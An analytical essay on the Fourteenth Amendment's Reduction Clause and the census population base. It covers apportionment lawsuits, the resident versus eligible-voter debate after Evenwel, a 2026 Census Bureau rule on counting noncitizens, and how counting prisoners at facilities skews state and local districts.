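Citizens for Constitutional Integrity, a nonprofit with members in New York, Pennsylvania and Virginia, sued the Census Bureau in November 2021. The nonprofit said the bureau had ignored the Reduction Clause when it calculated the 2020 apportionment, and that those three states had received too few seats as a result. The complaint asked the court to cancel the apportionment, temporarily restore the previous one, and order a new calculation.

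The group's lawyer, Pettinato (2022), argued in *Plaintiff's Points and Authorities in Support of Its Renewed Motion* that states deny the vote to every citizen who is not registered, and that Wisconsin's photo identification law had disfranchised 300,000 registered voters. The claim about registration is hard to accept in full, since many people could register easily and choose not to. In 1901 Crumpacker did not count ordinary registration rules as denials.

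A data scientist reran the 2020 apportionment for the group under different assumptions. The table shows the change in each state's seats.

| What counted as a denial | New York | Pennsylvania | Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being unregistered, in every state | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Wisconsin's photo ID law only | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | −1 | +1 | +1 |

Wisconsin loses a seat in the last two rows. New York gains only when the calculation penalizes Wisconsin and no other state.

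A federal court can hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, meaning an injury that the defendant caused and the court could remedy. Three judges dismissed the suit in April 2023 because the group had not shown that the bureau's failure caused its injury, and the appeals court agreed in September 2024. Wilkins wrote that the group needed a "feasible, alternative methodology" that treated all states alike. The group had examined Wisconsin's identification law without checking whether New York, Pennsylvania or Virginia had laws that would also reduce their counts.

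To meet this standard, the group would have had to do the following.

1. Define which laws and practices deny or abridge the right to vote.
2. Estimate how many adult citizens they affect in each of the fifty states.
3. Reduce every state's population count by the proportion affected.
4. Run the apportionment formula on the reduced counts.
5. Show that New York, Pennsylvania or Virginia would then have another seat.

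Other states had shown something similar. In a 1992 case, Montana could show that it would gain a seat under its preferred formula, and in 2002 Utah could show that it had lost a seat because of one census practice. But both states used figures the bureau already had, and the figures for the second step do not exist. The first row of the table comes closest to what those states showed, since it treats every state alike and gives Virginia a seat. But it leaves out the identification laws that the group itself considered denials, and the court did not discuss that row separately in its reasoning.

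The group also argued that it was asserting a right to a proper procedure. Courts relax the standing rules in such cases, so the group might not have needed to prove that a new calculation would help its members. Wilkins rejected the argument because the group objected to the content of the bureau's report, not to how the bureau issued it.

A small change in a state's count can move a House seat. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Michael L. Rosin in Support of Petition* (Rosin, 2025) shows that New York would have taken the last seat in 2020 from Minnesota if Minnesota's count had been 26 people lower. Rosin concludes that enforcement could plausibly have given New York the seat. But enforcement would have lowered New York's count too. The gap was so small that, leaving other states aside, the seat would have gone to whichever of the two excluded the smaller share of its citizens. The close result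 makes it likely that enforcement would move a seat somewhere, but a court could not tell from it which state would gain the seat.

Rosin's second example uses figures that Texas gave in a 2015 case over its identification law, which add up to 608,470 voters without the required documents. He subtracts that number from the state's 2020 count and finds that a seat would move from Texas to New York. This understates the penalty, which would remove more than one person for each excluded voter. But the calculation has the same weakness as the group's argument about Wisconsin, because it leaves every other state's count unchanged. It also relies on figures from before 2017, when Texas softened the law after losing in court.

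In January 2025 the appeals court declined to rehear the case, and none of its judges, Wilkins included, asked for a vote. In April the group asked the Supreme Court to take the case. The government waived its right to respond (Sauer, 2025, *Waiver*), and the Court declined to hear the case on June 23 (Levitt, *Citizens for Const. Integrity v. Census Bureau*). Such a refusal does not decide what the clause means. Magliocca and Tolson had urged the Court to take the case while there was time to think, because they expect the next challenges to come after the 2030 census, when elections will be near (*Amici Curiae Brief of Gerard N. Magliocca and Franita Tolson*, 2025).

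### What stood in the way

The lack of data was an obstacle in 1870 and still is for anyone who sues, but it does not explain the inaction under Jim Crow. By 1904 it was common knowledge that Mississippi and its neighbors had excluded most Black men, and a reduction based on a rough estimate would have been much more accurate than no reduction. Congress could also have ordered a new count. Zuckerman proposed that census takers ask citizens whether officials had stopped them from voting and why, and that a congressional committee judge the answers. His question would have missed people who had given up trying, but some states might have lost seats even with a low count.

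Nobody has the job of applying the penalty, either. The amendment provides that a state's count "shall be reduced" but does not assign the task to anyone. In the recent case, the Census Bureau's lawyer said the bureau had neither the authority nor the tools to do it, and could not say who did. Wilkins argued in a separate opinion that the bureau already calculates the apportionment for the president and must therefore make sure it complies with the Constitution. Magliocca and Tolson instead read current law as requiring a formula with no place for a reduction. In their view, Congress has in effect forbidden enforcement, which it has no power to do. On either view, a short law assigning the task to the bureau would solve the problem.

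Congress has had little reason to pass an enforcement law. Members from the states that would lose seats vote on enforcement, and those states still have the seats because the clause has not been enforced. But the extra seats alone did not decide the 1901 vote. Even if opponents of Crumpacker's motion had held all 19 seats that Platt's later bill would have cut, the motion would still have lost by 117 to 94 without those seats, and by 117 to 113 if supporters had held them. It failed because many northern members did not support it. Some had voting restrictions at home to protect, since Massachusetts had a literacy test and Rhode Island had been at greater risk than any southern state under the 1870 figures. Others, as MacNeill argues of the 1920s, thought their party had more to gain from white southerners.

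The exception for crime matters more now than it did in those years, when poll taxes and literacy tests caused most disenfranchisement. People with felony convictions are now the largest group of adult citizens whom states openly bar from voting, and after *Richardson v. Ramirez*, states can bar them without losing seats. Even in the 2021 lawsuit, the plaintiff had to treat citizens who could not register because of a conviction as though they could vote.

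Courts have rejected each challenge on different grounds. The *Saunders* court left the matter to Congress, the *Lampkin* court wanted to see whether new laws would work, and the recent rulings demanded proof that depends on data the government does not collect. A plaintiff with a good national survey of voters and enough money to analyze it might be able to supply that proof, but would still have to persuade judges to accept one definition of "abridged" for all fifty states.

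### Have later laws made the clause unnecessary?

Southern politicians claimed that the Fifteenth Amendment had canceled the penalty. Rankin told the House in 1921 that once the Constitution prohibited racial exclusion, there was nothing left to penalize. But Congress passed the law enforcing the penalty in 1872, two years after the Fifteenth Amendment, which suggests it thought the penalty still applied. The penalty was also most useful while the ban on racial exclusion went unenforced. Rankin's claim was convenient for him, because his own state was violating that ban with little interference.

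The Voting Rights Act is a much better reason to think the clause has lost its purpose. It gave the federal government power to suspend literacy tests and register voters directly, and it brought millions of Black southerners onto the rolls, which the threat of losing seats had never done. Wiki Law School calls Section 2 "little more than a historical curiosity," which is a fair description of its practical effect. States now exclude far fewer people for reasons other than crime than they did in 1900, so the penalty would be smaller too.

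Still, Congress can repeal or weaken a statute, and in 2013 the Supreme Court disabled the part of the Act that required states with a history of discrimination to get federal approval for new voting rules. The Act also deals mainly with discrimination, while the clause covers any denial of the vote except for rebellion or crime.

The difference would matter if a state legislature stopped holding presidential elections and chose the electors itself, as some supporters of the losing candidate wanted after the 2020 election. Froomkin and Eisner argue in *The Second Coming of the Second Section* (2024) that the Fourteenth Amendment gives strong protection against this. Since the state would be denying the vote to nearly every adult citizen, the formula would reduce its population count almost to zero. Texas would drop from 38 House seats to the minimum of one, and from 40 electoral votes to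 three. But the reduction would come only with the next apportionment, as much as ten years later, so the legislature's choice of president could take office before then.

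## Whether to count all residents or only eligible voters

Even if no state wrongly kept a citizen from voting, districts would still hold different mixes of voters, children and foreign residents. Mapmakers therefore have to choose between representational equality, where each representative serves the same number of residents, and electoral equality, where each eligible voter's vote has the same weight.

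Suppose Districts A and B have 100,000 residents each. District A, which has many young families and recent immigrants, has only 40,000 eligible voters, while District B has 60,000. To equalize the number of eligible voters, a mapmaker has to move 10,000 of them from B to A, along with their children and noncitizen neighbors. If the people moved are typical of District B, the total is about 16,667 residents.

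| What the map equalizes | Residents, A and B | Eligible voters, A and B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 100,000 and 100,000 | 40,000 and 60,000 | A vote in A weighs 1.5 times as much |
| Eligible voters | 116,667 and 83,333 | 50,000 and 50,000 | A's representative serves 1.4 times as many people |

Districts can have equal numbers of both residents and eligible voters only if eligible voters make up the same share of residents in every district. Mapmakers can sometimes get closer to this within a state by mixing neighborhoods, but they can't do the same across states because state borders are fixed.

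### The cases from Reynolds to Evenwel

The U.S. Supreme Court required equal legislative districts before it had to address whether to count all residents or only eligible voters. In *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964), voters from the Birmingham area challenged Alabama's legislature, which had not redrawn its districts since 1901. Jefferson County, with 634,864 people, had one state senator, as did Lowndes County, with 15,417. The Court held that both houses of a state legislature must have districts of roughly equal population.

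The opinion described the injury sometimes as unequal representation of people and sometimes as unequal weight of votes. In Alabama both complaints supported the same result, so the Court could use either. But about four-fifths of the people in Lowndes County were Black, and none of its Black residents was registered to vote. Districts of equal population would have ended the county's advantage over Birmingham, but the votes of its white residents would still have carried extra weight because their Black neighbors were counted but not registered.

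Two years later, in *Burns v. Richardson*, the Court allowed Hawaii to apportion its legislature by registered voters rather than all residents, because counting the state's citizens would have produced nearly the same result. Hawaii used registered voters partly because of the many soldiers and tourists on Oahu. The island had 79 percent of the state's residents but 73 percent of its registered voters, so it received 37 of the 51 house seats instead of 40. The Court warned that counting registered voters could reward officials for keeping people off the rolls.

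*Burns* also contains the sentence that supporters of a narrower population base quote most. Florida's *Petition for Rulemaking to the Census Bureau, U.S Department of Commerce* cites it to argue that states need not count "aliens, transients, short-term or temporary residents" when they draw their own districts. The sentence in *Burns* also lists people who have lost the vote because of a criminal conviction.

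In *Garza v. County of Los Angeles* (1990), a federal appeals court had to choose between districts with equal numbers of residents and districts with equal numbers of eligible voters. The county's supervisors had split up Hispanic neighborhoods to protect incumbents, and a judge ordered a new map with a Hispanic-majority district. The county objected that this district, though equal in population, had far fewer citizens old enough to vote. The appeals court upheld the map. It reasoned that equalizing voters would put more people in districts with many noncitizens and children, making it harder for residents of those districts to reach their supervisor. Judge Alex Kozinski dissented in part, arguing that the Supreme Court's cases mainly protect the equal weight of votes.

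The Supreme Court took up the conflict in *Evenwel v. Abbott* (2016), the Texas case. The largest and smallest state senate districts differed by about 8 percent of the average population, within the 10 percent that courts usually accept. The gap in eligible voters was more than 40 percent. Two residents of districts with many eligible voters argued that the Constitution required Texas to equalize the number of eligible voters rather than residents.

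All eight justices rejected the claim. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's opinion for the majority pointed out that the Fourteenth Amendment apportions the House by total population, and found it implausible that the same amendment forbids states to do so. She also relied on the states' long practice of doing so. The plaintiffs had suggested that Texas could roughly equalize the numbers of both residents and voters across districts, but Ginsburg noted that they never produced a map that did this.

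The Court decided only that a state may draw districts with equal numbers of residents. It left open whether a state may instead equalize the number of eligible voters, as Texas had argued. Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito agreed with the result but not with the majority's reasoning. Thomas thought the Constitution left the choice to the states, while Alito wanted to wait for a case in which a state had actually drawn districts by eligible voters.

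### What the Reduction Clause adds

Those who would count only eligible voters can cite the Fourteenth Amendment's Reduction Clause as some support. Under the clause, a state that bars half its eligible men from voting loses half its count, as if only voters were counted. On this view, the amendment already reflects the principle that people without a vote should not add to the power of those who have one.

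If no state barred anyone from voting, the Reduction Clause would leave every state's count unchanged. But a true voter base would still favor states with more voters relative to their population, which is why New Englanders opposed it in 1866.

In *The Penalty Clause and the Fourteenth Amendment's Consistency on Universal Representation* (2021), Ethan Herenstein and Yurij Rudensky therefore read the clause as compatible with representing everyone. It punishes a state for shutting out citizens who should be able to vote, but does not imply that children or foreigners have no claim to representation.

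This is the better reading of the text, but it doesn't settle what *Evenwel* left open. The clause divides House seats among states, and a state that draws its own legislative districts with equal numbers of eligible voters takes nobody's vote away. Alito also doubted that Section 2 contains any single theory of representation, since its drafters were fighting over how much power each region would have. The clause supports a narrower principle, that a state should not benefit from excluding people it ought to let vote.

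### The case for each base

The argument for counting all residents has four steps.

1. Laws and public services affect everyone who lives in a place.
2. Representatives serve all of these people, by helping with their problems as well as by voting on laws.
3. A representative's time is limited, so people in larger districts get less of it.
4. Districts should therefore have equal numbers of residents.

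The first step is hard to dispute. James G. Blaine said in 1866 that women, children and others without a vote may have "as vital an interest" in the country's laws as voters do (quoted in a letter from House Oversight Democrats to the Census Bureau, 2026). The second step is weaker. A member of Congress may well help a noncitizen with a lost benefit check, but the Iowa councilman who hardly thought of prisoners as his constituents would not have served them better if his ward had been smaller.

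The argument for counting only eligible voters starts from accountability.

1. Representatives answer to the people who can remove them from office.
2. Every citizen with the right to vote should have an equal share in that decision.
3. Equal populations give some voters a larger share merely because more children or foreigners live near them, so districts should have equal numbers of voters instead.

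The problem with counting only eligible voters is that legislatures have a large part in deciding who is eligible. Constitutional amendments now forbid the worst exclusions, but a state can still take the vote from people with felony convictions and then leave them out of the count. Most of the people left out would be children, and the 2020 census counted about 73 million of them. Their parents would share a representative with more people than adults in a retirement town would. Eligible voters are also hard to count, because the census does not ask who is eligible to vote and estimates from sample surveys are rough for small areas.

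A controlled population changes the balance between these arguments. States X and Y from the first example have 100,000 voters each and differ only in that State Y also holds 200,000 captives. If all residents count, State Y gets 15 of the 24 seats. Each representative in either state serves about 33,000 people, so representational equality holds exactly, even though the extra seats go to the captives' controllers.

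If only voters count, each state gets 12 seats and the controllers gain no seats by holding people. State Y then has about 41,700 residents per seat, compared with 25,000 in State X. Enslaved people would have lost nothing by being left out of the count, but people whose representatives do sometimes help them could.

A voter base also gives a state more seats when it extends the vote to more of its residents, but a resident base does not. Suppose State Y frees its captives and lets 70,000 adults among them vote. Under a voter base, it now has 170,000 of the 270,000 voters and gets about 15 seats. Under a resident base, it already had those seats because it counted the captives. Still, the existing voters might refuse the extra seats if the new voters would elect somebody else, as many white southerners did despite the threat of the Reduction Clause.

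### The rule proposed in 2026

The Census Bureau has proposed a population base between all residents and eligible voters. Its rule of September 10, 2026, *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), would count only citizens and lawful permanent residents (green-card holders) toward House seats after the 2030 census. In 2020 the Bureau counted foreign citizens where they lived and slept most of the time, regardless of legal status, and left out only those visiting the country.

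The "usual residence" rule narrows what it means to be in a state, without openly excluding anyone from the "whole number of persons in each State" that the Fourteenth Amendment requires the government to count. The first census law, in 1790, assigned people to their usual place of abode, and the census has used some version of this test ever since. The details have changed, most notably in 1970, when the Bureau began counting soldiers stationed overseas toward their home states.

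Massachusetts challenged the counting of overseas personnel in the 1990 census, but the Supreme Court upheld it in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), explaining that usual residence can include "some element of allegiance or enduring tie to a place." The Census Bureau builds on that phrase to argue that people without permission to settle permanently lack sufficient ties and allegiance to the United States, and so have no usual residence in the country. Roll Call's *Census overhaul proposed by Trump administration could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes the conclusion that they are not "true inhabitants" or "members of the body politic."

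The proposed test would exclude many people besides undocumented immigrants. MALDEF (2026), a Latino civil rights organization, quotes the test as leaving out anyone whose legal status is "less durable and indefinite in length" than a green card. That excludes foreign students and temporary workers. It also excludes refugees and people with asylum, whom an earlier draft would have counted, according to Talking Points Memo's *Trump Admin Officially Moves to Reshape National Political Power With New Changes*. To tell these groups apart, the Bureau is considering asking about legal status on the census form and using government records.

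Supporters are right that "whole number of persons" has never meant everyone on American soil. Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah pointed out in 1989 that a literal count would include tourists, diplomats and even an occupying army. Missouri's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) extends this argument to anyone without a legal right to stay indefinitely. Missouri compares such people to tourists because the law does not let them form a permanent home, or domicile, in the United States. It also argues that Congress assumed in 1866 that most foreigners would become voters within a few years, and that only green-card holders can expect to do so now.

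The comparison with tourists is weak. The usual residence test leaves tourists out because they have a home somewhere else, but a roofer who has lived in Houston without papers for fifteen years has no other home. Missouri's argument about future voters is better, but it does not fit the rule, because federal law requires refugees to apply for green cards after one year, and many are on their way to citizenship.

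*Franklin* is also less help than the Bureau suggests. The Court let the government use allegiance to include people who were physically absent, a choice it said the Constitution allowed but did not require. It did not say that the government could use a lack of allegiance to exclude people who were present. The phrase also covers allegiance *or* an enduring tie to a place, and someone can have a strong tie to Ohio with no permanent right to remain in the country. Green-card holders usually remain citizens of another country, so the rule depends mostly on permission to stay.

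Opponents also rely on the Constitution's wording. House Oversight Democrats note that it names one group to leave out, "Indians not taxed," and that Congress used the same words in the apportionment statute. They argue that Congress could have named other groups if it had wanted to leave them out. In 1980 a federal court said in *Federation for American Immigration Reform v. Klutznick* that undocumented immigrants were clearly "persons," although it dismissed the case because the plaintiffs lacked standing.

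Missouri answers that the framers could not have had undocumented immigrants in mind, since federal law did not exclude any immigrants until 1875. But federal law already barred traders from bringing Africans into the country as slaves after Congress banned the trade in 1808. Traders smuggled them in anyway, and slaveholding states got three-fifths credit for them. No census asked whether an enslaved person had arrived legally.

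Other objections concern the quality of the count. The civil liberties group ACLU (2026) warns that immigrant families may not respond, so the census would also miss the citizens who live with them. The rule would also change where the census counts everyone else. The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026) reports that the census would count people where they lawfully spent the most days between January 3 and April 1, with tax records as support. Farmworkers, students and retirees who spend the winter elsewhere could be counted in the wrong state. The proposal would also remove the census questions on race and ethnicity. Twenty-six senators, including the Republican Lisa Murkowski, objected to both parts, according to the Office of Senator Angus King's *King, Colleagues Defend “Clear Meaning of the Constitution” From Proposed Census Change*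 (2026).

### How many seats would move

About 16 million immigrants lack permanent status, by a Pew Research Center estimate that Roll Call cites. At 761,000 people per seat, that is the population of 21 House seats. But every state has some of these people, and a state loses representation only if its share is above average. If a state has s seats, a fraction a of its residents drops out, and the national fraction is A, its representation changes by roughly

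s × (A − a) / (1 − A)

seats before rounding. The main estimates are as follows.

| Estimate | Who is left out | Seats that move |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, for 2020 | Undocumented immigrants | California, Florida and Texas lose one each; Alabama, Minnesota and Ohio gain one each |
| Missouri's expert, for 2020 | Everyone without citizenship or a green card | California loses three; Missouri, Ohio and West Virginia are among the gainers |
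| Missouri's expert, for 2030 | The same group | Eleven in all; California loses three, and Illinois, Massachusetts and New York one each |

It looks doubtful that Missouri would have gained a seat in 2020. Its complaint puts the state's undocumented immigrants at 77,000 and its temporary visa holders at 36,000, together about 1.8 percent of residents, compared with 4.8 percent nationally. With these figures, the formula gives Missouri an extra quarter of a seat, which would matter only if the state was already close to a ninth. Its priority value for that seat would be about 712,000. The last seat usually goes to a state whose priority value is close to the average population per seat, which would be about 724,000. For that average to fall to Missouri's level, the rule would have to exclude around 21 million people nationally. The experts may have used a higher estimate than Pew's.

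The complaint also claims that migrants skew Missouri's own legislative districts. Its main example compares a district where about 1,000 of 37,760 residents have immigration cases with one that has at most 100. Removing those people from both counts would leave the districts' populations about 2.4 percent apart, far less than the 8 percent gap in Texas that the Supreme Court accepted. Missouri's smaller complaint is about money, since hundreds of federal programs use census data to divide funds. One of them, a highway safety program, gave the state $8.3 million for 2026. Three-quarters of the program's money is divided by population, so leaving the same people out of every state's count would raise Missouri's payment by less than $200,000.

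It is also unclear whether the rule would help the party proposing it. Political Wire's *Trump's Census Proposal Could Cut Seats From Red States* (2026) quotes a New York Times analysis that found Texas could lose a seat. Roll Call reports a 2025 study in *PNAS Nexus* that found excluding undocumented immigrants would have had a roughly neutral effect on control of the House and the Electoral College since 1980. Florida petitioned the Census Bureau for the same rule, counting only citizens and green-card holders, even though Pew had listed the state among those likely to lose seats.

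Florida may care more about its own districts. It argues in its petition that data on legal status would let states leave noncitizens out when they draw state and local maps, and *Evenwel* left open whether states may do this. The Star Tribune's *Immigrant rights groups seek to dismiss a Republican lawsuit to exclude noncitizens* reports that a Republican redistricting expert had concluded that drawing districts based on the number of adult citizens would favor Republicans and non-Hispanic white voters.

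### The lawsuits and the present state of the rule

The Senate voted twice in 1989 to exclude undocumented immigrants from the apportionment, but neither measure became law. In July 2020 President Donald Trump ordered the Commerce Department to leave them out. The Supreme Court dismissed a challenge as premature in *Trump v. New York*, the department missed its deadline, and President Joe Biden canceled the order on his first day in office. In 2024 the House passed a bill to exclude all noncitizens, including green-card holders, but the Senate did not pass it.

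Republican-led states then sued. Four attorneys general filed in Louisiana, in a case on hold since 2025, and Missouri filed on January 30, 2026, asking for a new count for 2020 and a different one for 2030. Neither suit produced a ruling on who counts as a person in a state. Schneider (2026), in *Missouri drops lawsuit after Trump administration unveils proposal to cut unauthorized immigrants*, reports that the Commerce Department asked for a pause over the summer because it was preparing a rule that might satisfy Missouri. The state dropped the case in September, after the proposed rule appeared.

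The Bureau extended the public comment period from October 13 to November 2 and received nearly 150,000 comments. Most opposed the rule, according to the Census Project. In Congress, 153 House Democrats wrote to oppose it and 45 House Republicans wrote to support it. Talking Points Memo's *Former Census Directors Issue Rare Rebuke of Controversial Rule* (2026) reports that six former census directors, who had served under presidents of both parties, urged the government to abandon it. A coalition of 24 attorneys general and two governors also objected. They estimated that the rule could leave out more than 600,000 residents in New Jersey alone, according to Knapp's *NJ could lose representation and federal funding under Trump census proposal* (2026).

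In mid-November the rule was still a proposal. If the Bureau adopts it, opponents are likely to sue, and New York's attorney general has said she is exploring her options. A commentary in The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, supports a narrower count but argues that Congress should make the change by law, because the next administration could rewrite a regulation and move the seats again.

### Noncitizens have neighbors but no owners

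MALDEF compares counting only eligible voters to the three-fifths clause, arguing that both treat some people as less than whole persons. The comparison gets the politics of slavery backward, because leaving enslaved people out of the count, as Gouverneur Morris wanted, would have reduced their owners' political power.

Leaving out noncitizens takes power from their neighbors, who, unlike slaveholders, do not own them and cannot stop them from moving away. If 5 percent of a state's residents lack green cards, counting them gives each voter there about 5 percent more weight than a voter in a state with none. That is a real departure from electoral equality, but much smaller than the 40 percent that State Y's voters gained from the three-fifths count. Every voter in the state shares the gain, including those who want the noncitizens deported.

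Missouri suggests that California and New York protect undocumented immigrants partly because they gain seats from them. Texas and Florida are evidence against this, because Pew estimates that each gained a seat in the same way, yet their governments have pushed for more deportations. A state can make itself more or less attractive to immigrants, but it cannot force them to live there, as slaveholders forced enslaved people and states force prisoners. Any incentive from the count is weak compared with voters' existing views on immigration.

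The case for exclusion therefore cannot rest on stopping controllers from profiting, so it must rest on electoral equality or on some idea of who belongs to the political community. Electoral equality does not support the Bureau's rule, which would still count green-card holders and children, who cannot vote in federal elections. The remaining dispute is whether a permanent visa is a better sign of belonging to the political community than years of living in a place.

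Some noncitizens are under more control than others. A farmworker on a temporary visa may depend on one employer for the right to stay, and an employer can threaten to report an undocumented worker who complains. Neither employer gets the worker's vote or a private share of the state's extra seats. The government has complete control over people in immigration detention. The 2020 census counted them where they were held, so nearby voters gained representation from people who could not leave, as voters near prisons do.

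## How the census counts prisoners and what that does to districts

Immigration detainees are a small share of the people the census counts behind bars. *Prison Gerrymandering Distorts Representation* (Herzig 2026), a study for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that in 2020 state prisons held nearly 1.1 million people, local jails about 550,000 and federal prisons about 150,000. The Census Bureau counted them in the facilities that held them, and 48 states do not let people in prison vote. When officials draw districts from these counts, free residents near a prison share their representative with fewer other free residents than people elsewhere do. Critics call this prison gerrymandering, though most of the effect comes from the census rule and occurs even when the officials drawing districts have never considered it.

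### The usual-residence rule

The usual-residence test, which dates from 1790, assigns people to the place where they live and sleep most of the time. In its final criteria for the 2020 census (Federal Register 2018), the Census Bureau adds that this may not be the person's legal or voting residence. Emery and Royer write that the census has counted prisoners at the prison since the Founding. But according to Herzig, no instruction explicitly ruled out counting them at home until 1990. Where prisoners were counted hardly mattered before the prison population began to rise steeply in the 1970s.

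For most people in state prisons, the test points to the prison. Opponents reply that prison stays are short. Aleks Kajstura (2026) of the Prison Policy Initiative, which campaigns against the practice, reports that 42 percent of people who left state prisons in 2018 had served less than a year. But people with short stays make up a smaller share of those inside on Census Day than of those released, because people with long stays are more likely to be there on any given day. Suppose a prison admits 100 people a year for six months each and another 100 for five years each. Half the people it releases have served less than a year, but on any given day it holds 50 short-term prisoners and 500 long-term ones.

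*The U.S. Census Bureau aims to count each person once*, from the demographic research group PRB, reports that 48 percent of the 2.2 million people in adult correctional facilities in 2017 had lived at a different residence a year earlier. So about half had been in the same place for at least a year, and some of the others had probably moved from another prison.

The test fits jails much less well. The Census Bureau's *2020 Census Residency Rules and Criteria* has a separate rule for jails and certain other group facilities, which assigns people to the facility where they are on Census Day. Someone who has waited three days in jail for a bail hearing therefore counts as a resident of the jail until the next census, despite living and sleeping somewhere else for the rest of the year. Kajstura puts the average jail stay at 23 days.

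### Soldiers and students

The National Academies' *Once, Only Once, and in the Right Place* (2006) lists college students, patients and prisoners as major groups who could arguably be counted at either a facility or a home. The Census Bureau does not always count people where they sleep.

| Group | Where the Bureau counted them in 2020 | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Troops on a short deployment overseas | The U.S. base they left | They will return there |
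| Troops stationed overseas | Their home state, for House seats only | They keep ties to the state |
| College students who live at college | The college | They live and sleep there most of the time |
| Boarding school pupils | Their parents' home | They are young, depend on their parents and will probably go back |
| Prisoners | The prison | They live and sleep there most of the time |

The Bureau counts boarding school pupils at home, even though they sleep at school for most of the year, because of their ties to home and their likely return. This is hard to reconcile with how it counts prisoners, most of whom will also go home. A prisoner's tie to home may be weaker, since he may have lost his apartment while a pupil still has a bedroom, but both sleep elsewhere, so where they sleep can't justify counting them differently.

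The Census Bureau counts college students, like prisoners, where they live. But most students are old enough to vote and can usually register in the college town, so counting them there adds possible voters as well as residents. Unlike prisoners, they also ride the town's buses, rent its apartments and can leave when they like.

Before 1970, except in 1900, the census did not assign troops stationed overseas to any state, according to the Census Bureau. During the Vietnam War it began assigning them to the state they had declared when they joined up, and in 1990 it did the same for the Defense Department's civilian staff abroad. The Supreme Court upheld the 1990 count in *Franklin v. Massachusetts*. Herzig concludes from *Franklin* that enduring ties should decide where people are counted, including prisoners. This overreads the ruling, which only permitted the government to consider such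 ties. *Franklin* would help the Bureau defend a decision to count prisoners at home, but it does little to require one.

### Nearly 78,000 comments and one line in 2026

In 2016 the Bureau asked the public about its proposed rules for 2020. Of the 77,995 comments it received, 77,887 were about prisoners. Of those, 77,863 were in favor of counting prisoners at home, four were in favor of counting them at the prison, and twenty were neutral. A first round of consultation in 2015 drew only 262 comments on all subjects, so the 2016 total probably reflects a well-organized campaign more than a sudden rise in public interest in where people are counted.

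Most commenters argued that counting prisoners where they are held moves political power from their home communities to the places around prisons. Some added that prisoners have no ties to the area, did not choose to go there and do not plan to stay. On the other side, one commenter pointed out that prison towns provide emergency services and maintain the roads, and another worried about the work of collecting and checking home addresses. One estimate put the cost of interviewing every prisoner in the country at about $250 million.

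The Bureau kept its rule of counting prisoners at the prison. It said that counting them anywhere else would be less consistent with usual residence as the 1790 law established it, since most people in prison live and sleep there most of the time. It added that drawing districts is the states' job, and offered to help any state that wanted to count prisoners elsewhere in its own data, without changing the official count. This division of labor is reasonable, but it weakens the Bureau's case for treating the prison as the right place to count prisoners for every purpose.

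The Prison Policy Initiative objected that the Bureau had agreed to count deployed troops and juveniles in treatment centers at home after receiving far fewer comments about them than about prisoners. Forty-four people had written about overseas troops, and one of them opposed the change because it would make the rule for prisoners harder to defend.

The rule proposed in September 2026 keeps the practice in a single line, which Kajstura quotes: "Persons confined at correctional or detention facilities, including juvenile facilities. Counted at the facility." The line gives no date or period, and Kajstura asks whether it covers people in custody on Census Day, at any time during the count, or for most of it. The answer matters much more for someone who spends a week in jail than for a prisoner serving ten years.

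The line also seems inconsistent with the rest of the proposal. The Bureau relies on "allegiance or enduring tie" to leave out most noncitizens without green cards, including people who have lived in one city for decades. Yet it assigns prisoners to towns where few of them have any tie beyond being imprisoned there.

### Why a prison matters more in a small district

If a state house district of 40,000 people includes 4,000 prisoners, its 36,000 free residents have the representation of 40,000. Each therefore has about 11 percent more representation than a resident of a district without a prison. In general, if prisoners make up a share s of a district, each free resident has 1/(1 − s) times the usual representation.

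Each home district loses less than the prison district gains. If the 4,000 prisoners came in equal numbers from ten city districts, counting them at home would add 400 people, or 1 percent, to each. Even in districts that none of the prisoners came from, residents' votes count for less than votes in the prison district.

The same number of inmates makes up a larger share of a small district's population than of a large one's. The table shows a prison with 1,200 inmates in four kinds of district.

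| District | People in the district | Prisoners' share | Extra weight of each free resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. House | 761,000 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| State house | 40,000 | 3% | 3% |
| City council ward | 4,400 | 27% | 38% |
| County board district | 2,400 | 50% | 100% |

The effect on how many House seats each state gets is smaller still. A prisoner held in his home state adds one person to that state's total whether the census counts him at the prison or at home. Only prisoners held outside their home state can change the apportionment, and all federal prisoners combined are equal to about a fifth of the population of an average House district.

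Counting prisoners where they are held distorts local districts the most. In Anamosa, Iowa, two write-in votes elected a councilman in a ward that had about 1,300 prisoners and fewer than 60 free residents after the 2000 census. Each free resident had more than twenty times the voting weight of a resident in another ward. In Lake County, Tennessee, prisoners made up about 88 percent of one county commission district, which gave each free resident there roughly eight times the usual weight.

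On maps this small, officials can also choose who benefits. When Concord, New Hampshire, redrew its wards in 2021, the city council shifted the boundaries so that both of the city's prisons, with 1,379 inmates, were in Ward 5 instead of Ward 3, which gave Ward 5's voters the extra weight. Census errors also matter more at this scale. Kajstura reports that the 2020 census put at least one prison or jail in every state in the wrong location. Most of these facilities held few people, but some held hundreds or thousands, enough to fill a council ward.

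### Measuring the effect on state houses

Herzig studied the lower houses of 11 states. Herzig picked states with high imprisonment rates and wide racial gaps in imprisonment, large nonwhite populations, or gerrymandered maps, so they are not a random sample.

No public national record exists of where prisoners lived before their arrest. Herzig therefore used estimates by Rory Kramer, Denise Wilson and Brianna Remster, who assigned state prisoners to the county that sentenced them and distributed them among its census blocks by race. A block with 1 percent of the county's Black residents was assigned 1 percent of the county's Black prisoners. The data exclude federal prisons and local jails.

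Herzig first applied the new counts to the existing maps. A state house district can normally be up to 5 percent larger or smaller than the average. With prisoners counted at home, 104 of the 1,194 districts in the 11 states would break that limit. The last two columns show the gap between each state's largest and smallest districts, as a percentage of the average.

| State | Districts | Districts outside the limit | Gap with census counts | Gap with prisoners at home |
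|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | 100 | 4 | 7% | 16% |
| Georgia | 180 | 0 | 3% | 7% |
| Illinois | 118 | 0 | under 1% | 4% |
| Mississippi | 122 | 13 | 10% | 18% |
| Ohio | 99 | 17 | 10% | 17% |
| Texas | 150 | 23 | 10% | 13% |
| West Virginia | 100 | 19 | 10% | 14% |

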